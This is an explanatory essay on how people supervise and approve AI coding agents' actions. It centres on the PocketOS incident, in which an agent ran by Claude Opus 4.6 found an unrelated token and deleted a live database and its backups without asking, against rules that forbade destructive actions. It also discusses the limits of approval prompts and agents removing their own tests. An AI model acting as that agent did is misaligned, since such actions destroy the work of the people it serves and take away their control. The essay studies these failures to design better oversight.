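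Accounts differ on the study's best-known figure. According to Fortin, an interactive session spent about 80% of its time idle, waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports instead that waiting for people caused 80% of the delays, which could be a much smaller share of the session. If Fortin is right, doubling the agent's speed would shorten a session by only 10%, while halving the person's response time would shorten it by 40%.

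Although an idle agent costs little, the waiting gives people a reason to answer faster or to let agents carry on without them. CIO's *AI agents popular for programming* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which users let agents work alone for longer and longer. In the longest sessions, that time almost doubled. This may be partly because the agents have earned users' trust.

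### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental firms. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main events but not on who was at fault.

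The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that some credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. This required a token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage anywhere in the account. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system executed it immediately. The volume held the live data, and deleting it also deleted its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

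Crane blames Railway for giving every token blanket authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token led users towards the broadest kind. A narrower token might not have been enough, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. A token for managing a live website's domains would probably need access to the live environment, so it might still have allowed the storage there to be deleted.

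People had several chances to prevent this before the agent started. Crane could have kept the token where the agent couldn't find it, or kept a recent backup with another company. Railway could have made its tokens safer.

The agent's clearest chance to stop and ask during the run came when it lacked the access it wanted and began looking for another key. Crane's project rules and Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user requested them, but these rules were only text in the prompt. Neither account mentions a request for approval before the command ran.

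Such an approval request might not have saved the data. The command identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb" and didn't show that it held live data. A person who believed, as the agent apparently did, that this was a test volume could have read the command carefully and still approved it. To be useful, the request would have had to show that the volume held the company's live bookings and all their backups.

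Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface for programs, which the agent used, had no such delay. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had to run on a three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect cars.

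On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got everything back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer asks for them. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

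The incident became famous partly because of the agent's reply when Crane asked for an explanation. It wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and it listed the rules it had broken. This confession, as Crane calls it, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, and less reliable than the record of its commands, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an accusing question. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning didn't match what had driven their behaviour.

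Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including those that programs request, and delays the deletion of backups too. If that rule had been in place in April, Crane could probably have reversed the damage within minutes, without anyone having to approve anything beforehand.

### Making approval harder, and rarer

Mitchell and colleagues want people to think harder about the decisions that reach them. A person might have to write down an answer before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state which assumption an approval rests on. The harness could group related actions so that the person can judge them together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers could also ensure that the person who approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval. The target at He and colleagues' company is an example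 of this conflict of interest, since it counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for a careful rejection.

Some experimental evidence supports adding effort. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so people will probably switch such features off if they can.

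Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them, as airports do with fake images of weapons in baggage scans. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about each planted error immediately afterwards might avoid this. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that measuring how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data.

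Supervisors don't have time for all of this unless they have fewer decisions to make. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, and only five of the requests are for irreversible actions. A supervisor who spends ten seconds on each request needs 33 minutes to read them all. If the supervisor saw only those five, they could spend more than six minutes on each in the same time.

Which five actions these are depends on the circumstances as much as on the actions themselves. Deleting a volume was irreversible on Friday afternoon, as far as Crane could tell, and became reversible when Railway changed its rule. Editing a file is harmless if the project keeps its history. An email can't be recalled. Anyone can take a list down from the notice board, but that doesn't undo the embarrassment of a member whose name was on it by mistake. An undo period protects only against damage that somebody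 notices in time. PocketOS's customers needed their bookings the next morning, but nobody might notice a deleted archive for months.

### The case for giving up approval of single actions

Some would go further and stop asking people to approve individual actions. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* recommends that people audit the rules and limits under which agents work, rather than each transaction. It argues that a security strategy has already failed if it relies on a person spotting a tiny deviation in a log of 10,000 lines. VentureBeat's *Enterprise MCP adoption is outpacing security controls* reports that Resolve AI is close to giving agents standing authorisation in a few "generally safe" cases, such as coding, although many businesses still want a person to review the work.

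They have a good case for most actions. An approval given without reading offers no protection, yet creates a record that somebody checked. At He and colleagues' company, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review, and the available measures of quality did not worsen. At PocketOS, a key with narrower permissions or a delayed deletion would have been more dependable than a tired person asked to enter a confirmation code. Crane draws a similar conclusion about instructions in prompts, and wants the systems that receive an agent's commands to enforce the limits.

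But "coding" is too broad a category to call safe. The PocketOS agent was a coding agent on a routine task, and the danger came from a key it happened to find. Limits also cover only what somebody foresaw, and auditing them takes the same technical skill that Mitchell and colleagues expect to fade. Moving people from checking actions to checking limits also leaves open Bainbridge's question of who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working.

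It makes sense to require human approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo. Crane proposes that a person confirm a destructive action in a way the agent can't complete alone, such as by email or by typing the volume's name.

### When the requirements change

Each of these remedies depends on somebody knowing what the agent is supposed to do. In the treasurer's project, what the agent was supposed to do changed several times in three days.

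An agent's permissions have to change with its specification. When the treasurer asked for email reminders on Tuesday morning, the agent needed access to the club's email account. When the committee objected that evening, the agent no longer needed it, but nothing in the program would fail if the treasurer forgot to withdraw it. Like Crane's token, the access would remain available for uses nobody intended. A harness could tie each permission to the requirement that justified it and remove both together, but a person would still have to recognise that the committee's complaint cancelled the requirement.

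Automatic checks have a similar weakness. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for anything that doesn't require judgement, and fatigue doesn't affect a test suite or proof checker. But when a requirement is cancelled, as with the emails, someone has to remove its tests. If an agent may do this whenever it thinks a requirement has changed, the check is no longer independent of the agent. It seems reasonable to let agents add tests freely but have a person approve the removal of any test that used to pass, since such removals should be rare and significant.

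When requirements change, reviewing an agent's work at milestones, or once a day as in the ten-day experiment by Nijkamp and colleagues, works better than approving every step, because the reviewer sees enough at once to judge whether the project is still going in the right direction. But anything the agent builds between a change of mind and the next review may be wasted, so whoever changes the requirements should be able to interrupt the agent without waiting. The agent may also do something irreversible before the next review, so irreversible actions still need limits or separate approval.

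Approval at the moment of acting has one advantage over rules set earlier, because it can catch a change that nobody told the agent about. Suppose the treasurer had authorised the reminders on Tuesday morning and then forgotten, after the committee's meeting, to tell the agent to drop them. An agent with standing authorisation would send them on Wednesday. An agent that had to ask "Send reminders to these 14 members now?" would be asking the one person who knew they should no longer go out. That works only if the treasurer reads the question, which is more likely if it is the only one that day.
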